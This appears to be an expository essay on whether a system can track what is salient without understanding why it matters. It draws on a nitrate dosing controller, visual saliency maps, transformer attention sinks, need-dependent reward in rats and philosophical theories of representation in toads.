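# Whether a system can track what is salient without understanding why it matters

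## Tracking, salience and understanding: what the question asks

Many devices and organisms respond reliably to some feature of their surroundings. A thermostat responds to temperature, a smoke alarm to particles in the air, and a hospital's software to signs that a patient may die. The question is whether such a system can pick out what matters and act on it correctly without understanding why it matters. It belongs to the philosophy of mind and to epistemology, the theory of knowledge, and has become a practical question about artificial intelligence. People answer it differently, partly because they disagree about the machines and partly because they mean different things by "salient", "understand" and "matters". A very simple machine is enough to illustrate most of these differences.

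### A controller with a fouled sensor

Hydroponic lettuce grows with its roots in water and takes most of its nitrogen from nitrate dissolved there. Suppose a controller's only input is an electrode that measures the nitrate in the tank, and it runs a dosing pump whenever the reading falls below 120 milligrams of nitrate nitrogen per litre. *Nutrient Sensing, Monitoring, and Control for Hydroponic Crop Production in Smart Greenhouses* (Majumder, Reza and colleagues, 2026) describes threshold dosing as simple and robust, though growers mostly apply it to the water's acidity and electrical conductivity.

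The arrangement works for some weeks. Then slime and mineral deposits build up on the electrode, and its signal drifts about as fast as the plants use up the nitrate. The display stays at 160 while the true level falls to 60, and the controller does nothing.

This error is easy to produce. The software converts the electrode's voltage to a concentration on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold change corresponds to roughly 59 millivolts. A voltage error of only about 25 millivolts is therefore enough to make 60 read as 160. *Fouling Control of Ion-Selective Electrodes (ISEs) in Aquatic and Aquacultural Environments* (2025), a review of such probes, gives example drift rates of 1 to 10 millivolts an hour. Even the slowest of these would produce the error in about a day.

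The consequences for the crop are serious. Kleiber, Treder and colleagues (2025), in *Different effects of a cultivar and nutrition on the response of lettuce*, grew three varieties in solutions with 62 to 150 milligrams of nitrogen per litre and found significantly lower yields where nitrogen was scarcer. The tank will not stay at 60 either, because the roots keep taking up nitrogen and the pump adds nothing. Becker, Urlić and colleagues (2015), in *Nitrogen Limited Red and Green Leaf Lettuce Accumulate Flavonoid Glycosides*, grew lettuce at about 10, 42 and 168 milligrams per litre and found that the nitrogen level clearly affected growth. They harvested when the plants in the two higher-nitrogen groups had formed marketable heads.

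A night watchman with the controller's display and instructions would also have let the plants starve, because he would have had the same bad information. The starvation alone therefore does not show that the controller lacked understanding. The difference between the controller and someone who knows about plants appears when there is further evidence to use. Lettuce short of nitrogen loses chlorophyll, as Becker and colleagues measured, so its leaves turn pale. A grower who sees pale leaves beside a reading of 160 has a reason to doubt the reading, because she knows what nitrate does for a leaf. The controller cannot use the leaves to check the electrode, and adding a camera would not change that unless someone also supplied the connection between pale leaves and low nitrate.

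Engineers can supply some connections. Majumder and colleagues describe checks that flag a sudden change in a reading when no dosing or dilution accounts for it. Such a check would miss a slow drift, but an engineer could add another that raises an alarm when the reading stays flat for days while the plants are feeding. The improved controller would have saved the crop. Whether it would have understood anything more, or its designers would only have foreseen one more way to fail, depends on what "understanding" means.

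### The terms

A system tracks a variable when it has an internal state that reliably varies with that variable and affects what the system does. While the electrode was clean, the number in the controller's memory tracked nitrate. After the fouling, the number still varied with the voltage at the electrode and still controlled the pump, but it no longer tracked nitrate. The voltage was a proxy from the start. A proxy is a variable measured in place of the one that matters, and the two can diverge. Conductivity is a looser proxy because it reflects all the dissolved salts together. Majumder and colleagues point out that it can stay within its acceptable range while individual nutrients run low.

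Competence is reliable success at a task across a stated range of conditions, so a claim of competence applies only within that range. One automated electrode system in the same review kept its typical error below 20 milligrams per litre in solutions holding between 40 and 1,200, and the reviewers warn against assuming the same accuracy in untested solutions. The tank controller was competent with a clean electrode even though it failed with a dirty one, a condition its competence never covered.

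Relevance is an item's bearing on a given goal or outcome, whether or not any system prioritizes the item. It changes with the circumstances. In *Niveles críticos N-NO3⁻ y clorofila en hojas de lechuga*, Flores and Yupanqui (2026) grew lettuce in four-litre cups and got their heaviest plants at about 56 milligrams of nitrogen per litre, with lighter ones at higher doses. In their cups, a true level of 60 would have been nearly ideal and 160 too much. Neither the controller's reading nor its threshold distinguishes that set-up from the tank.

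Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief or a map is. The controller's "160" is false, but it can be false only if it is about the nitrate, because as a report of the voltage it was accurate throughout. Plausibly, the number is about nitrate because an engineer calibrated the electrode and labelled the display. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, meaning aboutness that a thing has only because its makers or users interpret it that way. They have long disputed whether a detector could have any other kind.

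People understand why something is so when they grasp what makes it so, and they show this by explaining it and by saying what would change if conditions changed. The grower can explain why a shortage of nitrate stunts lettuce and say what she would expect if she doubled the dose. Theories disagree about what this grasp consists in, but the controller has shown no sign of it on any of them. Understanding doesn't guarantee competence, either. A botanist might well dose the tank by hand less accurately than the pump does.

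### Salience as priority, as feeling and as judgement

Salience, in its most general sense, is the priority a system gives to one item over others in processing or action. The tank controller barely qualifies because it receives only nitrate readings, and its designers selected nitrate when they chose which sensor to connect. A controller that also received temperature, acidity and oxygen readings, and dealt with nitrate first, would itself be giving nitrate priority.

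*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise texts at controlled lengths and traced which questions about each text the summaries could still answer. The models' priorities for what to keep were layered and largely consistent across model families and sizes, but they matched human judgements of importance only weakly. The models' introspective reports did not reveal these priorities, so a machine can have a stable order of priority that it cannot state.

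In ordinary speech, salience usually means something felt, like the pull of a phone that beeps during a concert. In *The Ethics of Attention*, the philosopher Sebastian Watzl defines attention as the activity of regulating "priority structures", which order the parts of a person's current mental life by how much priority each has. Salience is the passive force on that activity, the degree to which a mental state commands priority whether or not the person wants it to. In conscious experience, the ordering appears as a difference between centre and periphery, and salience is felt as a pull. Watzl allows that the same ordering may also hold between unconscious states, so even his account, which begins with human experience, leaves room for priority without feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a continuing controversy over whether attention requires consciousness or is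 sufficient for it. A ranking of inputs inside a controller is therefore not evidence that the controller feels any pull.

In *Salience and what matters*, the philosopher Sophie Archer gives a more demanding account. She imagines a diner too struck by a blind date's looks to notice the date's rudeness to the waiter. We blame the diner for this, although nobody can just decide what will strike them. Archer concludes that we are blaming the diner for an evaluation. In a case like this, she argues, finding the looks salient is judging, perhaps implicitly, that looks are what matters here, and that judgement grows out of a longer-standing outlook on what matters in general.

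Archer herself discusses some awkward cases. A fire alarm seizes the attention of people who know it is only a test. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to stop thinking about unwashed hands while judging that their child's story about school matters far more. Archer considers two replies, that "salience" has a thin sense and a thick one, or that the alarm is not properly salient at all, but does not commit to either. The first seems easier to accept, since the alarm plainly does stand out.

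If all salience were a judgement that something matters, no system, including a machine, could find an item salient without some grasp that it matters, and the question would be settled by definition. Archer does not claim this about all salience. Her account covers only whole persons, not processing below that level, and she argues from blame, which nobody seriously directs at a machine such as a dosing pump. The fire alarm example also suggests that, even in people, something can take priority without being judged important.

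### Two questions in "why it matters"

A person who complains that the controller "doesn't know why nitrate matters" might mean that it can't answer a causal question or that it can't answer an evaluative one. The causal question is why a variable affects an outcome. Plants build proteins and chlorophyll from nitrogen, and they stop growing without it. The evaluative question is why the outcome is good or bad, and for whom. A failed crop is bad for the grower who needed to sell it and perhaps for the people who would have eaten it, but it is harder to say whether it is bad for the lettuce.

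The same causal facts can support opposite judgments. Becker and colleagues deliberately kept the plants in their trial short of nitrogen to see how a shortage changes the compounds in the leaves. They found that flavonoids and related substances, which may be good for human health, rose as nitrogen fell. A grower with pale, underfed lettuce to sell would have considered the shortage a loss.

Suppose a simulation program predicts the weight of a lettuce at any nitrogen level and lays out each step, from uptake at the root to dry matter in the leaf. This explanation covers the causal question in detail but leaves out the evaluative one, because the program contains nothing about whether small heads would ruin a grower or simply be a result for a researcher. The grower's young son can answer only the evaluative question. He knows that his family lives on the income from the lettuce, and he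 can say exactly why a dead crop would be bad and who would suffer, but he has never heard of nitrate.

Someone can also notice the right thing without evaluating it correctly. Watzl borrows an example from the philosopher Nicolas Bommarito of a teenager, influenced by Nietzsche, who attends closely to his parents' support and takes it as proof of their weakness. He notices everything they did for him, as a grateful child might, but interprets it differently.

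The two complaints about the controller also need different remedies. An engineer could at least partly address the causal complaint by adding a model of how lettuce grows. It is much less clear what would address the evaluative complaint, or whether an engineer could add it.

### Five descriptions of a system

People who say that a machine "knows" the nitrate is low may mean any of five things, which can be ordered from least to most demanding.

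1. The system responds to the variable. The pump starts when the reading drops.
2. It selects the variable over others. With several readings available, it gives nitrate priority.
3. It represents the variable as something. It has a state with a content, such as "the nitrate is low", and the content fixes when the state is mistaken.
4. It can explain the variable's bearing on the outcome, and say what would happen if the level, the crop or the light were different.
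5. It cares about the outcome. The death of the plants counts as bad from its own point of view, and not only from its owner's.

Selecting and representing are easy to confuse. *Salience Perspectives*, a work in the philosophy of language and epistemology, distinguishes them using two newspaper articles that contain the same information but give different parts of it priority by putting them in the headline.

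The order reflects how much each description claims, but a system can satisfy a later description without satisfying every earlier one. For example, a hungry dog cares about its dinner but can't explain anything about nutrition, and the simulation program can explain a great deal even though, as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't care about anything.

Almost everyone would agree that the tank controller responds to nitrate, at least while its electrode is clean, and that it neither explains nor cares. People disagree about whether it represents the nitrate as low, because that description may come entirely from the engineer's interpretation. With a language model that can discuss plant nutrition at length, they disagree instead about whether its explanations come from a grasp of the causes and whether anything is at stake for it.

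Disputes of this sort mix two disagreements. The first is about which of the five descriptions a given machine satisfies. Experiments can help with this, though researchers need a theory of representation or of caring to determine what would count as evidence. The second is about which of the descriptions understanding requires. A philosopher who thinks that explaining is enough may say that a machine understands why nitrate matters, while another denies that anything can understand this without a stake in whether the plants live. They could agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it understands.

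## How machines are made to pick out some variables and ignore others

A system's priority for one variable over others can come from a constant set by its designer, the contrast between part of an image and its surroundings, numbers adjusted during training, or the current state of a body. How much we can infer when a system picks out the right thing depends on which of these sources the priority came from.

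### A fixed threshold

A smoke alarm has the same design as the controller in the lettuce tank. Its sensor turns the density of particles in the air into a voltage, and the siren sounds when the voltage crosses a fixed threshold.

As with the tank, the designer decided in advance what the alarm would respond to by choosing the sensor and the constant. Smoke from burnt toast triggers the siren just as smoke from a burning sofa does, provided it reaches the set density. Even if an engineer added a carbon monoxide sensor and a rule ranking carbon monoxide above smoke, that ranking would stay the same at any hour, whether or not anyone was home, until somebody rewrote the rule.

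### Contrast in an image

A program can also compute new priorities for each input. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program that selects which part of a picture to process first, with a design based on the early stages of primate vision.

The program takes a colour image, usually 640 by 480 pixels, and makes a series of smaller and blurrier copies. It then subtracts a coarse copy from a fine one, point by point. The difference is large for a bright spot on a dark background and almost zero for a spot as bright as its surroundings. The program does this for seven features: brightness, red against green, blue against yellow, and edges at four angles. It uses six pairs of fine and coarse copies for each feature, which produces 42 maps of local contrast.

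Combining the maps is harder, because an object that stands out strongly in one map could disappear under the noise of the other 41. Itti and colleagues therefore boost any map that has one outstanding peak. The program rescales each map to a common maximum M, finds the average m of the map's other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)². If M is 10, the multiplier is 64 when the other peaks average 2, but only 1 when they average 9. The program adds the boosted maps into one map each for brightness, colour and orientation, boosts those again, and averages them to produce the saliency map, which holds a single number for every location.

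A network of simulated neurons then picks the location with the highest number and suppresses the others. The focus moves there, and the program inhibits that location for roughly half a second to a second of simulated time so that the network can pick the next highest. In one photograph, the network picked an orange telephone box first.

The program reproduced some well-known features of human vision. Itِ selected a bar with a unique colour or orientation first, however many other bars surrounded it. When the target was the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, its search time grew with the number of bars, as it does in people. In ordinary photographs, most of the places it selected contained things such as faces, flags, buildings or vehicles. It also found traffic signs quickly, although nobody had designed it for that.

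A program that measures contrast can pick out traffic signs without any sense of what matters on a road, because people paint the signs to contrast with everything nearby. The program relies on the sign-makers having already made the relevant objects salient.

A program that selects whatever stands out can miss what matters to its user. Itti and colleagues state that only a feature with its own map can make an object pop out, so their program misses targets that differ from their surroundings in some other way, such as by containing a T-junction. The program also depends on contrast between neighbours, so it would probably select one pale lettuce in a green bed at once. If a nitrogen shortage turned the whole bed pale, no plant would differ from its neighbours and the colour maps would have no outstanding peak, although the grower would have far more reason to look.

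The program's selection thus depends on the image and on a list of features that its designers chose, not on any task or goal. Itti and colleagues mention related models that use knowledge of a target to give some features more weight, but that knowledge has to come from outside the map.

### Attention in a transformer

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, training takes over much of the designer's role. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Components called attention heads then pass information between the tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, set out the standard calculation:

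Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables with d columns and one row for each of the text's n tokens. The network computes them by multiplying the tokens' vectors by three matrices it learned in training. A token's row in Q is its query, which works like a search request. Its row in K is its key, which works like the label on a file, and its row in V is its value, the content it can pass on.

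Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped, so QKᵀ contains a score for every pairing of a query with a key. The score is high when the two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Dividing by √d, the square root of the number of columns, keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, so the weights are positive and sum to 1. Multiplying the weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values. In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

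Suppose an attention head can draw on only two tokens, with scaled scores of 2 and 0. e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, and dividing each by their sum, about 8.39, gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output is 0.88 times the first token's value plus 0.12 times the second's.

Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so scores of −98 and −100 give the same weights as scores of 2 and 0, about 0.88 and 0.12. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, even when every token matches the query badly. A weight of 0.88 therefore shows that one token matched better than the other, but not that it matched well.

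A token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose the first token has 88 per cent of the attention and a value of length 0.1, while the second has 12 per cent and a value of length 5. Their contributions have lengths of about 0.09 and 0.6, so the second token contributes nearly seven times as much as the first.

Attention is a much more flexible way to select information than a saliency map. Engineers don't list the features that matter, and the same word can receive a large weight from one query and almost none from another. The weights depend on the text and on the matrices learned in training.

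### Why a high weight need not mark importance

Attention weights are easy to display as highlighting over a text, and researchers once commonly treated the highlighted words as the model's reasons. Jain and Wallace tested this on a range of language tasks in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They compared the weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the result as no consistent correlation. Jain and Wallace also tried shuffling the weights. In a separate search, they often found weights that were very different from the originals but left the output nearly unchanged. If very different highlightings can accompany the same answer, the highlighted words are not obviously the reason for it.

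Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained models and reached a more qualified result. The item with the highest weight often affected the decision more than an item with a lower weight, but in many cases it had little effect.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the artificially constructed weights performed less reliably than the learned ones, so the existence of alternatives had not shown that the learned weights were useless as explanations. They proposed four tests for when attention can serve as an explanation, but *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that one of those tests itself turned up alternative weights. That review also notes that the dispute mostly concerned simple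 text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas a transformer has many heads and layers. Even on Wiegreffe and Pinter's account, a high weight has to be tested before it counts as evidence of importance.

Many attention heads in large language models put most of their weight on tokens that carry almost no meaning, which researchers call attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token, often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, went to that marker. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies and found the same pattern in image models, where the sinks are patches of background. They define a sink as a token that receives a lot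 of attention despite contributing little to meaning or to the task.

Sinks can also occur after the start of the text. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found that, in models working through mathematics problems, some tokens behaved normally in the early layers and became sinks in the middle ones. These tokens were also mostly uninformative. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that a translation model gave high attention to punctuation and to the tags that name a language, wherever they appeared.

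A widely discussed explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1, so a head that has nothing to contribute for a given token still has to put its weight somewhere. Putting it on a token with a very small value vector has little effect. Barbero and colleagues looked at a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. When there is no apostrophe, the head puts its weight on the start marker, which has the smallest value vector, and so adds almost nothing to the network's calculations.

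Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that a sink is unavoidable for one task of this sort. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer network put a substantial share of its attention weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero, it would have to shrink those tokens' values almost to nothing, and it could then no longer output their average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start marker at every position except the trigger. For networks with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer.

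The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo also showed that a variant of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 can solve it without putting any weight on the marker. In his experiments, the sinks disappeared when he switched to this variant.

Qiu and colleagues removed sinks from full language models in another way, by adding a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero. The head can then contribute little without putting most of its attention on a token where it has little effect. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7 per cent to 4.8 per cent, and the models did slightly better on most tests. If those large weights had marked something important in the text, removing them should have made the models worse.

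Sinks do have a use in ordinary transformers. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma's internal vectors. It spread much further when they removed the start marker. The marker absorbs attention, which keeps the tokens from mixing so much that they lose their differences. It therefore matters to the network even though it has no bearing on what the text is about.

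### Salience that depends on need

An animal gives food higher priority when it is hungry than when it is full. Nothing in a saliency map or an attention head corresponds to hunger. A thermostat has a very simple version of something like it, since it turns on the heating only when the room is cold.

Traditional models of how the body regulates itself work like a thermostat. When temperature or blood sugar strays from a set point, the body corrects it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that such models don't explain how an animal gets from a simple correction like "go eat" to a strategy for finding food in an uncertain world. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which actions bring the most reward, can explain the strategy but assumes the reward is already defined.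 Keramati and Gutkin combined the two by defining reward in terms of the body's needs.

Let hᵢ be the current level of some bodily variable, such as glucose or water, and let sᵢ be its set point. The drive D measures how far the body as a whole is from where it should be:

D = (Σᵢ |sᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The symbol Σᵢ means that the distances, each raised to the power n, are added up over all the variables. The numbers n and m control how sharply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an outcome, such as a meal, is the fall in drive that it causes:

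reward = D before − D after

For one variable with a set point of 100, and with n and m both equal to 1, drive is the distance from 100. At a level of 60, the drive is 40. A food intake of 10 raises the level to 70 and lowers the drive to 30, for a reward of +10. At a level of 100, the drive is 0, and the same intake raises the level to 110 and the drive to 10, for a reward of −10.

If drive were simply the distance, an intake of 10 would be no more rewarding to a starving animal than to a slightly hungry one. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m, and m larger than 1. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance.

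| Level before an intake of 10 | Reward with simple distance | Reward with n = 4, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10 | +1,500 |
| 60 | +10 | +700 |
| 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | −10 | −100 |

The same choice makes one need reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose an animal is 40 units short of food and 80 units short of water. A meal that closes the food gap by 10 gives a reward of about 134, compared with 700 for an animal that isn't thirsty. A drink that closes the water gap by 10 gives about 1,442. Water therefore takes priority without any rule that puts it first, and food would take priority if the shortages were reversed.

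Keramati and Gutkin proved that, as long as an agent values earlier rewards above later ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. They also simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials it never strayed more than 40 units away, because the small penalties near its starting point were enough to turn it back. It therefore learned to avoid the extremes without any information about what happens there.

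Need-dependent reward still relies on proxies. Food takes time to digest, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate its effect from taste and smell. Taste can mislead them, as a dirty electrode can mislead a controller, and this would explain why animals work for saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The proposal also fits an older experiment in which thirsty animals readily learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach.

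### Rats that sought a disgusting salt

Animals respond to cues that predict food as well as to food itself. Psychologists call the pull of such a cue incentive salience. It makes an animal approach the cue and work for the reward it predicts. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from enjoying the reward and from expecting to enjoy it.

In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) proposed that a cue's pull on an animal depends on both the cue's learned value, V, and the animal's present state. A positive factor, κ (kappa), represents the relevant appetite. It is 1 when the animal's state is the same as during learning, above 1 when the appetite is stronger, and below 1 when the animal is sated. In simplified form, the cue's pull is either V × κ or V + log κ.

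The multiplicative and additive versions differ in their effect when the learned value is negative. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the value of a cue for very salty water settled at −1.3. With κ at 5, multiplying by κ gives −6.5, which makes the cue more repulsive. Adding ln κ, about 1.61, gives about +0.3, which makes the cue attractive. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt changes the pull of salt cues but has little effect on sugar cues.

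Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested for such a reversal in 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever predicted neither solution. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

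After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of a sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers alone, with no salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change. Some days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, again before they had tasted the strong solution in their restored state.

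The timing of the test makes the result informative. Many models of learning store a single running estimate of how well things have turned out after a cue. For the salt lever, that estimate could only be bad, and it could improve only after the rats had tasted salt and liked it. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude that the rats must have stored more than a value. The rats remembered that the lever went with the salty taste, and their new bodily state gave that taste a new value when the lever appeared.

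*Reward Bases* proposes another way to do this, in which a learner keeps a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights each one by the current need, so that a cue's value changes as soon as the need does. How the brain does this is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in regions linked to dopamine, including the nucleus accumbens, but *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite.

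The rats prioritized the right thing in circumstances they had never experienced, which no smoke alarm could do. There is less reason to think they knew why salt had become valuable. The lever was not salty, and nibbling it had never produced salt. Robinson and Berridge also cite experiments in which rats with a new salt appetite did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it in that state. An animal that had worked out that it now needed salt should have been able to use that conclusion in both situations.

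### What need adds to a fixed detector

Replacing the threshold with a drive function would change little in a device with one sensor and one pump. The pump would still run when the level was low and stop when it was high enough. A drive function becomes useful when a system has several needs and many possible ways to meet them. A designer using fixed rules would have to write one for each combination of shortages and another for each new cue. With need-dependent reward, the priorities depend on the state of the body, and the system can learn to attach them to cues and actions that nobody listed in advance. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this approach to artificial agents, though whether anything matters to such an agent is a separate question.

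The set point, however, is given to the agent, just as the constant is given to the smoke alarm. Suppose a programmer changed it from 100 to 300, a level that would destroy the body. At a level of 100, an intake of 10 would now bring the agent a reward of 10 points instead of a penalty of 10. The agent would learn to climb towards 300 as efficiently as it had learned to stay at 100. Unless the damage affected one of its other variables, nothing in its calculations would count against the climb. The drive function measures distance from the set point and contains no information about why that distance is harmful.

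Evolution determined which variables the rat responds to, as the programmer did for the agent, generally with better results. A physiologist can explain that sodium holds fluid in the blood and allows nerves to fire, and can predict the effects of a worsening shortage. As far as anyone can tell, the rats approached the lever without any such understanding.

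## What a nutrient detector represents

The tank controller's reading plausibly gets its meaning from an engineer. A toad has no engineer, so if a state in its brain is about food, something other than an interpreter must make it so. A detector that fires when food is near might represent the food, or only a cue that usually accompanies it. It might also represent nothing and just be part of a causal process.

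### Covariation and error

The simplest account of representation is based on information. A state carries information about whatever it reliably varies with, as the depth of a footprint carries information about weight. On the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes it, so if a cell in a toad's brain fires when a worm crawls past, the firing represents worms.

Things other than worms can also make the cell fire. Wang and Ewert's *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads* mentions leaves moving in the wind among the things a toad may approach as if they were prey. If a leaf makes the cell fire, the crude account has to say that the firing means "worm or leaf", which makes it correct in both cases. Every further false alarm would widen the meaning in the same way, so the cell could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the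 "or". It is serious because philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a related difficulty. The brain's response to an object also varies with the light the object reflects and the image it casts on the retina, so covariation gives no reason to say that the response represents the object rather than the light or the image. The same problem arose with the fouled electrode, where the choice was between the nitrate and the voltage.

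A stricter link between state and world does not explain false alarms. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state indicates a condition only if, in the prevailing circumstances, it never occurs without that condition. A state that indicates worms in this sense cannot be a false alarm. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, because a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

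Biologists attribute functions without supposing a designer. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist, while the noise made no difference. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Theories that derive a representation's content from functions of this kind are called teleosemantic. They disagree about which function determines the content, and the toad is a good test case because much is known about how it picks out prey.

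### Worms and crosswise stripes

The neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues began studying this in the early 1960s. Ewert describes the basic experiment in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. A black shape circled a toad at constant speed against a white background, and the experimenters counted how often the toad turned towards it in a given time, such as one minute. They lengthened the shape along its direction of travel, across it, or both.

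Within limits, toads treated a shape as prey if it was elongated along its direction of travel, but not if it was elongated across it. A stripe was therefore an effective lure when it moved lengthwise, which the laboratory called a "worm", and a poor one when it moved crosswise, which it called an "antiworm". Toads made this distinction after metamorphosis even if they had never caught prey.

The toads' response depends closely on the pattern of light. Toads snap at the leading end of a black stripe moving across a white background, where a real animal's head would be. When the experimenters reversed the colours, the toads snapped at the trailing end and usually missed. In both cases they aimed at the edge where light changed to dark as the stripe moved.

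Ewert's group also recorded from T5.2 neurons in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. In freely moving toads, a wormlike stripe made a neuron of this type fire rapidly just before the toad turned towards it. When the same stripe moved crosswise, the neuron fired only one or two impulses and the toad stayed still. *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* also reports that the peak firing rate depends on the animal's motivation and attention.

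Two interventions provide stronger evidence than a correlation would that these cells play a role in prey-catching. When the researchers damaged the pretectal thalamus, a region that inhibits the tectum, both the cells and the toads stopped distinguishing worms from antiworms. The toads treated every moving object as prey and no longer tried to escape from anything. Electrically stimulating the layer containing the cells triggered prey-catching as if a suitable object were there.

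Ewert prefers to call the cells prey detectors rather than worm detectors, because they respond preferentially but not exclusively to wormlike objects. Beetles, woodlice and millipedes also fit the prey category. But by "prey" he means a category of moving shapes that he measured through the toads' behaviour, and the black shapes he used were all inedible, so his name for the cells does not establish whether their firing represents food.

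### Food, or something small that moves

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that what a state represents depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its consumer. For example, a frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things in response to a signal from its visual system. The consumer of that signal is the frog's prey-catching system. Millikan asks what had to be true on the past occasions when that system's use of the signal helped frogs survive, and so helped preserve such systems. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means roughly "frog food there". The signal need not have been very reliable, as long as food was there often enough to keep frogs fed.

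Karen Neander looked instead at what produces the state. A sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and selection can favour only a sensitivity that some ancestors had. No toad's visual system was ever sensitive to nutritional value, since it would respond in the same way to a real beetle and a paper one that looked and moved alike. The system can therefore have the function of responding to small, elongated, moving things, but not of detecting nutrition, and its firing means roughly that such a thing is present. Selection favoured the system because these things were usually edible, but on Neander's theory their edibility is not part of the content.

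Taken too far, this reasoning could imply that the toad represents the light on its retina, because it responds to that light too. Neander answers that the toad responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so it represents the object.

The two theories agree about many cases and disagree about the dummy.

| What happens | If the state means "food there" | If it means "something small, elongated and moving there" |
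|---|---|---|
| A healthy toad snaps at a worm | Correct | Correct |
| A healthy toad snaps at a black stripe moving lengthwise | Mistaken | Correct |
| A toad with pretectal damage snaps at a large square | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| An electric current makes a toad snap at nothing | Mistaken | Mistaken |

Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, proposes choosing between such theories by asking which contents fit the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test with the frog because the content it assigns includes being frog food but omits being small, dark and moving. Ewert's work largely supports him. Explaining how a toad's brain tells a worm from an antiworm requires mentioning length, direction and contrast but not nutrition, although nutrition is needed to explain why snapping has kept toads alive.

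Millikan's theory looks odder when applied to the kimu, an animal the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see red, and happen to escape the predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer predators this way, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a red flag planted among the predators would draw the kimu straight to them. Millikan accepts this result, but it is a real weakness in her theory, because anyone predicting where the kimu would go next would do better to think of the state as representing red.

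Neander's theory also faces objections. In their review of her book *A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that an account suited to the unconscious states of cognitive science explains the everyday aboutness she began with, such as that of tasting coffee. Other philosophers don't choose between "food" and a description of how the prey looks. Nicholas Agar gives the frog's state the combined content "small, dark, moving food", and David Papineau thinks that an animal without distinct beliefs and desires may have states with no determinate content at all. Papineau's view seems reasonable for toads, because "food" and "small, elongated and moving" each explain something, and it is hard to see what further fact about a toad would make only one of them right.

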